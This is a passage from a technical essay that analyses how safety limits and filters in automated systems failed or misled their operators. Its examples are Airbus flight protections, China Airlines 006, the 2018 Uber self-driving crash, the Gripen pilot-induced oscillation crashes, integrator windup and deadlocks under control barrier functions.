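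The aircraft was still in normal law when it reached the river, because the captain had started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, early in the emergency. It was flying slowly enough that the angle-of-attack protection became active late in the descent. Close to the water, the captain pulled the stick back to flare, which means raising the nose to soften the impact. In the last 50 feet, the stick was all the way back.

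During this pull, the protection let the captain demand maximum lift without risking a stall, which could have dropped the aircraft onto the water out of control. But it also gave the captain less than the stick position commanded. According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, an account in its accident library, the protection "inhibited the flare". The angle of attack rose from about 8 degrees to about 13, and the aircraft touched down at about 125 knots.

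The second effect came from features of the A320's control law that damp the aircraft's response. They kept the aircraft from reaching the maximum permitted angle of attack, whereas a projection would have taken it to that maximum and held it there. It is hard to say how much softer the landing would otherwise have been. A gentler impact would have been valuable, because this one damaged the rear fuselage and let water into the cabin, but there was very little height to achieve it and no engine power to recover from a mistake.

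The passive sidestick gave the captain no sign of this. According to the FAA's list of its findings, the NTSB concluded that pilots would better understand the aircraft's response if they learned that the protection can weaken stick inputs, and it recommended teaching this in ground school for Airbus crews. In *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a thread on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, one contributor asked why the board had not told Airbus to phase out the damping near the ground instead of relying on training. The question is fair, because a pilot who knows about the damping can try to arrive with more speed but cannot remove the damping in the last 50 feet.

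Airbus had changed the software after an earlier accident of this kind. On 7 February 2001, an Iberia A320 was landing at Bilbao in gusts when a downdraft hit it about 50 feet above the ground. Both pilots pulled back on their sticks and applied full power to climb away, but the angle-of-attack protection reduced their nose-up command. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the aircraft hit the runway at about 1,200 feet per minute, broke its nose gear and slid for about 1,000 metres. The official Spanish report, CIAIAC's *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), describes a combination of gusts, windshear and simultaneous stick movements that the designers had not considered. FlightGlobal reported that the protection had proved oversensitive to sudden changes in angle of attack combined with rapid stick movements, and that Airbus was modifying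 it for the second time. *A320, Bilbao Spain, 2001* records that the change later became mandatory.

### China Airlines 006: an autopilot that ran out of authority

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles when the outermost engine on its right wing stopped responding to the throttle. About a minute and a half later the engine failed completely. With more thrust on the left than on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. A pilot would have corrected this mainly with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move the rudder, so it turned the control wheel to the left to keep the wings level. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives the recorded values:

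| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:05 | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's maximum | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | Near the maximum | Wings level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

For the first minute or so, the autopilot's correction nearly tripled while the bank hardly changed. Then the correction reached its maximum, and within 15 seconds the aircraft was level and rolling the other way.

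The autopilot left the captain in much the same position as a silent substitution would have, although it was not a safety filter, since it was flying the aircraft itself and no rule forbade what it was doing. The captain could easily see that the aircraft was flying almost straight and level, and had no reason to think about how large a correction that required. The wheel turned in plain view, but pilots did not normally include it when scanning their instruments, and the captain's hands were not on it.

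The captain watched the airspeed fall from about 251 knots to 221, then disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. By then the aircraft was banked 64 degrees. It rolled all the way over, its nose as much as 69 degrees below the horizon, and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The crew were in cloud and thought their attitude indicators had failed, but the NTSB concluded that the instruments were working and the pilots were disoriented. The crew regained control at about 9,500 feet, after coming out of the cloud and seeing the horizon.

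The board named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also said the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. If the captain had been flying by hand, the growing force needed to keep the wings level would probably have alerted him to the problem.

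Rogers used this flight to argue against Airbus's 2.5 g limit. The recorder showed 4.8 g at about 30,500 feet and 5.1 g at about 19,000. These loads bent the wings, broke the landing gear's locks and tore off the outer parts of the horizontal tail, including the whole left outboard elevator. Yet the aircraft landed safely, with two serious injuries among 274 people. It had survived loads well above the required 3.75 g, and the recorded data around the 5.1 g peak show that the pull, which a 2.5 g limiter would have blocked, was slowing the descent.

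A 2.5 g pull may have been enough. Assuming, as a rough guess, a 68-degree dive at a true airspeed of 480 knots, the pull-out formula given earlier gives a height loss of about 7,100 feet at 2.5 g and 3,100 feet at 4.8 g. The aircraft had room for either above the ocean, but the crew didn't know which way was up. After the second hard pull, the aircraft slowed to between 54 and 110 knots, well below its stalling speed of about 155, and kept descending until the captain could see outside. The flight shows that a pull far beyond the limit can be survivable and can help to stop a descent, but not that this one was necessary.

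These two points are independent. Better information about the autopilot's correction would have helped before the aircraft rolled over, and authority to exceed 2.5 g could help only afterwards. The 747SP gave its pilots that authority without the information. A manufacturer could also build an aircraft with hard limits that gives pilots very clear information, or one that gives them neither the information nor the authority.

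### Norman's argument about feedback

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman used China Airlines 006 as a main example in a 1990 paper, *The "Problem" with Automation*. He thought the fault in such accidents lay in how little information the automation gave the people supervising it, though others often blamed too much automation.

The argument is that the equipment usually works well, and while it does, the crew neither manage the details nor hear about them. When a problem exceeds what the equipment can handle, the crew take over late, when the aircraft is already in trouble, and they don't know how it got there.

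Norman compared a captain who hands the controls to an autopilot with one who hands them to a first officer. For both captains, the flying has become "automatic" because they are no longer doing it themselves. But a first officer who had to turn the wheel further and further to fly straight would say so, probably well before the wheel reached its limit, while the autopilot had no equivalent warning.

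Norman thought automation had reached an awkward middle level. It was capable enough to take over the work, but it could not handle every abnormal situation or keep people informed as a colleague would. He did not conclude that designers should simply remove it. They could make it simpler or better at communicating, though he did not think a few more alarms would be enough.

China Airlines 006 fits this account well. The autopilot was already using much of its available correction more than a minute and a half before the captain disconnected it, so a plain message that it was running out of correction would have left time to act. But the flight also shows that pilots can miss information that is on display. The attitude indicator was right beside the airspeed indicator the captain was watching, and it showed a bank of more than 45 degrees before the captain noticed. The NTSB cited research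 and accident statistics suggesting that people are poor at monitoring automatic equipment for long periods. That supports Norman's case for something closer to a colleague's remark than another dial, but it also supports keeping the pilot's hands on the controls.

The Qantas 72 crew received too much feedback of the wrong kind. The December 2008 flight is the best evidence here for Norman's argument, because its crew knew what the fault looked like and which switch to press, and dealt with it in under half a minute. On Qantas 72, however, the aircraft could not have shown the crew what was wrong without detecting the fault itself, and unit 1 was labelling its false values as valid. Once the dive began, no message could have helped, because the captain was already making the right input and the computers were not acting on it.

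The Hudson and Bilbao landings fit less well. Both crews were a few seconds from touchdown and already pulling back on the sidestick. Even if a light had shown them that the protection was reducing their command, they could have done little about it, because the Airbus had no quick way to override the protection. The useful changes had to be made before the flight, in training or in the software.

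Norman's argument is therefore strongest for problems that build up over minutes, and it requires that the operator can do something effective about them. In the last seconds before an impact, or during a 1.8-second push, it matters much more whether the filter interprets the situation correctly and whether the pilot can overrule it. Norman doesn't deny this, but "inadequate feedback" doesn't fully explain the three Airbus accidents.

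### Why four accidents cannot settle the argument

All four flights are well known because something went badly wrong or, on the Hudson, nearly did. We can learn from them how limits fail, but almost nothing about how often. When a protection stops a tired crew from stalling and the flight lands normally, there may be no public investigation, so a collection of accidents will include most of the cases where limits did serious harm and very few of those where they helped.

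Qantas 72 is the only one of the four flights for which the investigators gave a rate. The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. It classed the accident as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic". Certification guidance allows no more than one hazardous event in 10 million hours, and the ATSB concluded that the design had met this standard. That is a reasonable description of the record, but one event gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. By the usual 95% confidence interval for rare events, one case in 28 million hours is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 1.1 billion hours to one in 5 million, which is twice what the guidance allows.

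Even an exact figure would cover only one fault in one method of processing data. It would leave out the other ways the protections could do harm and the stalls they prevented. If the protections prevented even one fatal crash in those 28 million hours, most people would accept an accident like Qantas 72 in exchange, since nobody died in it. We cannot tell from the four investigations whether they did.

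The choice of flights also affects which manufacturer looks better. Three of these accidents involved Airbus's hard limits, and the fourth involved an older Boeing with no comparable protection. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, would give a different impression. On each flight, a false angle-of-attack reading from a single sensor caused an automatic function to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not described the function in the pilots' manual before the first crash. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel or cut it off with other switches, and both crews used some of these before they crashed.

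## The Uber test car that was not allowed to brake hard

On the Airbus flights, software limited what the pilots could command, whereas in Uber's self-driving test cars, engineers limited how hard the software could brake. A safety driver behind the wheel could take over at any moment. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo XC90, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona.

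The crash is unusually well documented. The NTSB's final report is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the software. The car's computers stored both the actions the software planned and those it executed, so investigators could compare them.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its label and earlier positions. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions.

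| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected Herzberg by radar, about 350 feet away, and labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Changed the label to "other" and assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Changed it to vehicle, still stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Predicted that this vehicle would drive along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and "other" |
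| 2.6 | 44.6 | Changed the label to bicycle, stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Predicted that the bicycle would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Changed it to "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Changed it to bicycle, fully in the car's path, and began withholding the brakes |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
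| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengaged when the safety driver turned the wheel |

Herzberg was walking across the road from left to right. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The plan to pass her on the right failed within 0.3 seconds because she was walking into that path. The car slowed slightly before the alert because it was approaching a right turn at the next junction, not in response to her.

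### The limits and the withheld second

Uber's engineers had set two limits on planned braking. The car could decelerate at no more than 7 m/s², or about 16 mph every second. Its deceleration could change at no more than 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to the maximum.

If avoiding a collision required more than either limit allowed, the software started what Uber called action suppression. For one second it withheld the planned braking while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The safety driver could also take over during this time. If the hazard was still there afterwards, one of two things happened:

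- If braking within the limits could prevent the collision, the car braked, up to the maximum permitted.
- If it could not, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It did not use even the permitted 7 m/s² to soften the impact.

The first branch was mainly useful if the obstacle had moved or the software had misjudged it. It was unlikely to help with a real obstacle that stayed straight ahead, because suppression began only when the required braking was already over the limit, and another second of driving would normally increase the braking needed. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when suppression began. Stopping from speed v within distance d takes a constant deceleration of v²/(2d), which was about 8.4 m/s² at that point. One second later the car had 3.6 metres left and would have needed about 46 m/s², roughly five times what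 its tyres could deliver.

### Why this was not the nearest permitted action

A projection filter would have replaced the forbidden braking with the hardest braking allowed. Uber's rule could instead make the car respond more weakly to a greater danger. The car could brake at almost the permitted maximum straight away if that was enough to avoid a collision, but if avoiding it required slightly more than the maximum, the car withheld the braking for a second and might then only slow gently.

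The table below estimates the difference in speed, assuming that the car was 22.3 metres from Herzberg's position, travelling at 43.2 mph and already slowing at 1.2 m/s² for its turn. The NTSB does not give a rate for the gradual slowdown, so the 2 m/s² used here is a guess.

| Response starting 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate impact speed |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Gradual slowdown at 2 m/s² | 38 mph |
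| Maximum permitted braking, building up at 5 m/s³ | 30 mph |
| The same maximum, building up at 20 m/s³ | 22 mph |
| The same maximum, reached instantly | 18 mph |

The nearest permitted action would therefore have slowed the impact by about 9 mph and cut its energy by roughly 40%. It might not have saved Herzberg's life, but a pedestrian is considerably more likely to survive an impact at 30 mph than at 39. The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered more than the 7 m/s² maximum, which the car would have reached only just before impact.

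An engineer named Humphreys gave a more optimistic estimate in the UT Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop*, saying that braking could have cut the car's speed from 43 mph to 24 mph. That matches a constant deceleration of 6.5 m/s² for 1.3 seconds, the two figures in the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, which the final report later revised. The estimate leaves out the time the brakes take to reach that deceleration.

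Once suppression ended, the choice between the two branches made little difference. In the remaining 0.2 seconds, the limits would have let the deceleration rise by only 1 m/s², which would have slowed the car by about another 0.2 mph. Almost all of the lost braking came from the one-second suppression. But Uber had to change both rules to get the benefit of either, because removing the suppression alone would only have started the gradual slowdown a second earlier, and the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 38 mph.

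Police tests found that the car could brake harder, decelerating at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. If the brakes had taken full effect at once, it might just have stopped in time.

### Uber's reasons

Uber told the NTSB it was worried about false alarms, in which the software would detect a nonexistent danger and make a violent manoeuvre. This was a reasonable concern. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's self-driving cars 25 times between September 2016 and the crash, although the NTSB does not say how many of those collisions followed sudden braking. The board accepted that briefly withholding an action could make technical sense in a system still under development. It objected to combining this delay with a design that did not brake hard when braking could reduce the harm but not prevent the crash.

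False alarms are a poor justification for that refusal. The software had just spent a second checking, so a hazard it still detected was more likely to be real than when it first appeared. Uber could perhaps have replied that an obstacle that suddenly seems too close to avoid is often a sensor error, but braking at 7 m/s² for a false alarm is much less dangerous than not braking for a person, unless false alarms are very common.

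False alarms may have been common. Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees, reported that shadows from tree branches sometimes made the cars stop. Uber denied this and said the cars stopped for actual branches. Engineers decided in November 2017 that it was "better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation", according to an internal email quoted in the same article. They argued that a sudden manoeuvre was risky if the safety driver did not take over and other drivers were not paying attention.

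Two days earlier, a product document had set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a planned demonstration. Some employees believed that managers wanted a smooth ride to impress Uber's new chief executive. The timing fits that suspicion but does not prove it, and the engineers gave safety as the reason in their email. A few weeks later, the engineers restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

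### The Volvo system Uber switched off

The XC90 came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was meant to handle pedestrians. But Thatcham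 Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course at the correct speed, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

Volvo's braking would have started only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so the situation was not yet hopeless when suppression began.

### What the safety driver could know

To the safety driver, the suppression was a silent substitution, because the alert came a second after it began, 0.2 seconds before impact. Accounts of the alert differ. The preliminary report said the system was not designed to alert the operator at all, and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* put the alert at the start of suppression. The final report says explicitly that the driver got no alert when suppression began.

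Uber relied on the driver as the main protection in an emergency, so the driver had to know whether the car was going to brake. But a car that is about to brake for a pedestrian looks the same from inside as one that has not detected her, or one that has detected her and is suppressing braking. By the time the driver can notice the difference, it is too late to act. The slowing for the turn made this worse, since even a watchful driver could have mistaken it for a response to Herzberg.

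The only safe policy for a driver was to assume the car would never brake in an emergency, and to brake whenever in doubt. This fit Uber's procedures, under which drivers were supposed to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. But a driver who followed that policy would often have taken over when the car was about to handle the situation itself. Uber partly judged its progress by how far the cars drove without human help, and Business Insider reported that the company later admitted some of its measures had created "perverse incentives".

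An alert at the start of suppression would have helped, but probably not much. If the driver had taken a second to react, only 0.2 seconds would have remained for braking. Norman's argument about feedback applies better to the preceding four seconds, when the software kept changing its classification of what was ahead. An alert about that uncertainty could have come early enough for the driver to stop the car, but it might also have sounded so often that drivers learned to ignore it.

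The driver was streaming a television show on a phone. The driver looked down about 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before, and braked 0.7 seconds after hitting Herzberg. The street lighting was bright enough for a driver to see Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver leaving the preceding curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds.

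This inattention was predictable. The driver had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control, and research cited by the board shows that people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. Uber had also replaced its two-person crews with a single operator in the autumn of 2017, a few weeks before the engineers' email about suppressing emergency actions. Suppressing those actions made the cars more dependent on human supervision.

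### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed that December. By then it had made several changes to the car:

- The software no longer suppressed emergency braking, and it braked as hard as permitted even when it could only soften an impact.
- Braking could build up at 20 m/s³, four times as fast as before.
- Volvo's warning and emergency braking stayed on. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency, and the two companies agreed on rules for which system had priority.
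- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression. This is encouraging, but it does not show what would have happened at 45 mph in Tempe, because the cars were now driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

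Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber said this would have prevented the crash. With 4 seconds left, though, the car could have stopped by decelerating at about 2.6 m/s², well within the old limits. Uber's estimate therefore depends on better recognition and provides almost no evidence about the new braking rules, which matter when recognition fails.

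### The probable cause

The NTSB found that the crash probably happened because the driver, distracted by the phone, failed to monitor the road and the automated system. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cameras facing its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. The board also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

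That statement does not mention action suppression. The board addressed it in separate findings, concluding that refusing to brake when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads. Putting the driver first is defensible, because an attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash. But the same report describes humans as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber's design left nothing else to stop the car once the software had misjudged the situation. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, gave the two failures more equal weight in IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), describing the actions of both the driver and the automated system as symptoms of the company's ineffective safety culture.

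## Permitted steps that add up to failure: overshoot, the Gripen crashes and the stuck robot

Uber's software withheld braking that its own limits allowed. But a system can also fail while executing the nearest permitted action at every step. The simplest case needs only a limit and a controller whose output depends on past errors.

### A controller that does not know about the clipping

Suppose a thermostat set a heater's power in proportion to the present error alone, meaning the gap between the target and actual temperature. The heater would be off at the target temperature, so the room would settle slightly too cold. Many controllers therefore add a running sum of past errors, called an integrator, which keeps growing until the room is warm enough. This sum can grow far too large while a limit holds the output back, a problem known as integrator windup.

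For example, an object has to move from position 0 to position 10. At each step, the controller computes a movement of 0.2 × error + 0.1 × the running sum of errors, and a filter clips that movement to at most 1 in either direction.

| Step | Position before the step | Running sum | Requested movement | Executed movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 40 | 5.2 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 55 | 5.7 | 1 |
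| 11 | 10 | 55 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 15 | 14 | 45 | 3.7 | 1 |
| 19 | 18 | 19 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 18.3 | 10.7 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The object reaches the target after ten steps. The error is then zero, but the sum is still 55, so the controller requests another 5.5 and the object keeps moving at full speed. Eight steps later, the negative errors have reduced the sum enough for the request to drop below 1. The position peaks at about 18.3, then swings back to about 5.5.

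The same controller overshoots even with no limit, peaking at 14.7. But if it freezes its sum whenever the filter clips the command, the peak is only 11.4, and the object reaches the target one step later. The sum is useful for detecting commands that are persistently too weak. While the limit applies, the errors mostly reflect the fact that ten units take at least ten steps to cover, so adding them up doesn't help the controller.

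Freezing the sum takes a line or two of code, but the controller needs a signal that its command was clipped. This is easy when the same program computes and clips the command. If the filter is a separate component, it has to report the executed action back to the controller, which a silent filter doesn't do. Engineers often refine the rule so that the sum freezes only when the new error would push the command further past the limit. Otherwise an old, oversized sum could hold the command at the limit and never shrink. Another method subtracts from the sum part of the gap between the proposed and executed actions.

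### How a limit on speed becomes a delay

Suppose a control surface on a wing can turn at most 5 degrees in 0.1 seconds, and the pilot requests 20 degrees. After 0.2 seconds the surface has reached 10 degrees. The pilot sees the aircraft responding and reduces the request to 15. Since the surface is still below 15, its angle keeps increasing for another 0.1 seconds while the pilot is trying to reduce it. The surface is always moving towards the requested position as fast as it can, but the pilot experiences a delay.

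If the pilot moves the stick smoothly back and forth, the delay follows a formula. Let D be the highest surface speed that the stick movement calls for, and R the highest speed the surface can reach. Once D is about twice R, the surface zigzags at full speed and trails the request by an angle of

arccos(πR / 2D),

where one full cycle counts as 360 degrees. The lag is 38 degrees when D is twice R and 58 degrees when it is three times R. At one cycle per second, 58 degrees is about 0.16 seconds. When D is below R, the limit causes no lag at all, so nothing in the aircraft's response warns the pilot that the limit is near.

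The pilot's reaction to the lag can make it worse. The pilot corrects a roll, sees too little response and moves the stick further. The response then arrives late and too strong, so the pilot reverses with a larger movement, which requires even more surface speed and increases the lag. Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation. Hanke (1998), in *Phase compensation*, identifies the added lag as the primary cause of such instability when a surface reaches its maximum speed. Hess and Snell (1997), in *Flight Control System Design with Rate Saturating Actuators*, note that some of these oscillations have been catastrophic.

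### Two Gripen crashes

The JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter made by Saab, is aerodynamically unstable, so a small disturbance grows unless the computers keep correcting it. The computers make these corrections with the same control surfaces that carry out the pilot's commands. The surfaces can move only so fast, and the more of that speed the pilot's commands use, the less is left for keeping the aircraft stable. An aircraft of this kind can typically tolerate about 45 degrees of extra lag before its corrections start to make the motion worse. By the formula, a request 2.2 times faster than the surfaces can move would use up that margin.

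On 2 February 1989, the first Gripen prototype was landing at Linköping after its sixth flight when it began to swing violently from side to side, according to *The Gripen*, a history of the aircraft by the Swedish aviation museum Aeroseum. The test pilot, Lars Rådeström, tried to abandon the landing. FFV Aerotech's staff bulletin from the same day, *Haveri med JAS 39 Gripen* (1989), reported that the aircraft touched the runway, veered and overturned. Rådeström had only minor injuries.

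The cause was the software that turned stick movements into commands to the control surfaces. Aerogrammet (1989), a newsletter for employees of the same company, said that the rules for pitch control at low speed had delayed the pilot's commands so much that the pilot's inputs were out of time with the aircraft's movements. A parliamentary commission later found that the government should have told parliament more clearly about the control-system problems before this crash, according to FV-nytt's *Positivt innehåll* (1994).

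On 8 August 1993, Rådeström flew the first production Gripen in a display over the Stockholm Water Festival. Sweden's accident investigation board (SHK) reconstructed the flight in *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993). The aircraft was coming out of a slow left turn at about 300 km/h and an altitude of about 270 metres. Rådeström moved the stick right to level the wings and pushed it forward slightly. The aircraft rolled faster than it had in rehearsal and went about 20 degrees past level.

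The pilot's correction made the surfaces move at their maximum speed. From then on the aircraft responded later and later, and began to oscillate in both roll and pitch. After two swings it was banked 35 degrees to the right with its nose 7 degrees below the horizon. The pilot pulled the stick back hard. Because of the delays, the computers' stabilising correction was then acting in the same direction, and the nose shot up. The pilot pushed the stick fully forward, but the surfaces could not move fast enough to stop the nose rising. About 2.5 seconds after leaving the turn, the aircraft was out of control.

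The pilot ejected unhurt, and the aircraft fell on an island in central Stockholm. About 15 people reported injuries. Most were fairly minor, but one woman spent about three weeks in hospital with burns.

SHK blamed an imbalance in the control system, which let the pilot give commands faster than the control surfaces could carry them out. The pilot had flown the turn lower and at a higher angle of attack than the display plan allowed. This contributed, because above 20 degrees the aircraft switched off an automatic roll adjustment and the pilot had to hold the stick slightly to the right. But later simulations produced the same loss of control well below 20 degrees. According to SHK, a pilot in such an oscillation becomes another component of the control system and can escape only by letting go of the stick.

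### What the pilot and the engineers knew

The Gripen's small stick moved against simple springs, so pilots could not feel through it how hard the control surfaces were working. As with Airbus's sidestick, they could ask for more than the aircraft would deliver without feeling any difference. The Gripen also had a limiter meant to let pilots manoeuvre without worrying about the aircraft's limits, but it was unfinished. It could not hold the angle of attack down because that required control surface movement that was no longer available.

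The aircraft had a warning for control surfaces moving at maximum speed. But engineers had delayed all the aircraft's warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms, without analysing how this would affect each one. With other delays in the system, the pilot heard this warning more than two seconds after a surface first reached its maximum speed. By then the aircraft was out of control. Saab planned to remove the warning from production aircraft, and it had been judged distracting in an evaluation earlier that year because it sounded when pilots noticed nothing wrong.

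Saab's engineers had seen the danger in simulation, where a test engineer made the aircraft lose control with a few full stick movements. A test pilot repeated this, though less easily, and judged the safety margin sufficient. The report form was marked "No action". The review group argued that such movements did not resemble real flying tasks. SHK thought it reasonable to assume that pilots don't normally fly like that, but said the problem should have been analysed more deeply.

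Other simulations gave good reason for that analysis. In landing tests, pilots needed extreme effort just to keep control once the wing surfaces were moving at their maximum speed more than about 2% of the time. All three pilots in a comparison also moved the stick less in the simulator than in flight, and one moved it less than a fifth as much. The engineers had therefore based their picture of normal flying partly on conditions in which pilots were less likely to reach the limit.

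### The repair and its price

Flight International attributed both crashes to the combination of extreme stick movements and the limited speed of the control surfaces. Saab's solution was more filtering, placed earlier and designed with timing in mind. According to the magazine, Saab's P11 software added 11 filters across pitch, roll and yaw. They limited the effect of stick movements as the surfaces approached their maximum speed, and removed the delay when a pilot quickly reversed the stick. The magazine reported that Saab had completed 30 test flights with the software.

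The patent *Method and apparatus for phase compensation in a vehicle control system* describes one way to remove such a delay. The circuit measures the difference between the signal before and after the speed limit, filters this difference, and subtracts the result from the incoming command. The integrator repair similarly feeds back the difference between the proposed and executed actions.

In the earlier example, the surface had reached 10 degrees when the pilot eased the request from 20 back to 15. An ideal compensator would make the surface start falling immediately, following the direction of the pilot's change instead of the requested position. The surface may then briefly sit at 5 degrees while the pilot is requesting 15. This is usually worth accepting, because a pilot can correct a steady offset more easily than a delay. *Phase Compensated Rate Limiters for Alleviation of Pilot-Induced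 Oscillations* (Kendall, 2005) compared such limiters in simulations of an aeroplane prone to oscillating in roll, and found that they better met the criteria for avoiding oscillation.

French engineers took a stricter approach with the Rafale fighter. France's defence procurement agency told SHK that the engineers recorded how pilots moved the controls in a simulator and replayed those movements automatically across the whole flight envelope. Wherever the aircraft came close to a physical limit, they restricted the pilot's commands in software so that the stabilising system always kept enough authority, even if this meant ignoring the pilot in some situations. They accepted some loss of maximum performance.

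### Control barrier functions

The Gripen's hardware limited how fast its control surfaces could move. Robotics engineers often choose their own limits and want a proof that the machine will stay within them. A popular tool for this is the control barrier function, which limits how fast a machine may approach danger.

Let x be the machine's state, such as its position and speed. The barrier h(x) is a number that is positive at safe states, zero on the edge of the safe set and negative outside it. The filter requires that

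dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = a·h for some positive constant a. Then h can shrink only in proportion to its own size, so it never falls below h(0)·e^(−at) and never becomes negative.

For many machines, the state changes at a rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. The filter then solves this problem at every moment:

minimise ‖u − k(x)‖², subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

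Here k(x) is the proposed action, and ∇h(x) is the direction in which h rises fastest. This is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under linear constraints, and it finds the nearest action that satisfies the barrier condition. With a single barrier, the solution is a short formula. If the proposed action breaks the condition, the filter adds just enough correction in one direction to satisfy it. A cheap computer can do this many times a second, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

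### The stuck robot

Suppose a robot can move in any direction on a flat floor. A round obstacle of radius 1 is centred at the origin, and the goal is at (3, 0). The controller requests a velocity equal to the goal's position minus the robot's, which always leads to the goal if nothing is in the way. The barrier is h(x) = x1² + x2² − 1, with a = 1. The robot approaches from the left along the line through the obstacle's centre and the goal.

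| Position | Requested velocity | Executed velocity |
|---|---|---|
| (−3, 0) | (6, 0) | (1.33, 0) |
| (−2, 0) | (5, 0) | (0.75, 0) |
| (−1.1, 0) | (4.1, 0) | (0.10, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |

At (−1, 0) the condition becomes −2u1 ≥ 0, so the robot may not move to the right. The permitted velocity nearest to the requested (4, 0) is (0, 0), so the robot stops there permanently, which engineers call a deadlock. Moving sideways at (0, 4) is also permitted and would have started to take the robot around the obstacle, but that velocity is 5.66 from the request, while (0, 0) is only 4 away.

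The robot avoids the obstacle, as the filter guarantees, but doesn't reach the goal. Both components' proofs are correct, but the proof that the controller reaches the goal assumed that the robot would execute the controller's commands, and the filter changes them. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2021) gives the example of a spacecraft that avoids every collision but fails to dock because it is not pointing in exactly the right direction.

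In this example, the deadlock is fragile. If the robot touches the obstacle at an angle θ from the stuck point, it slides away from that point at speed 3 sin θ. Starting only 0.01 radians off, it takes about 1.9 units of time to get far enough around to head freely for the goal. Only an exactly aligned robot stays stuck, and sensor noise would soon break the alignment of a real one. If every deadlock were like this one, engineers could mostly ignore the problem.

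### When stuck points attract

Many deadlocks are worse. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, also used a round obstacle and a robot that could move in any direction. The important difference was that the pull towards the goal was six times as strong horizontally as vertically. The goal was at the origin, and the obstacle had a radius of 1.5 and its centre at (0, 3). A robot that started at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, still got stuck at the obstacle's top edge.

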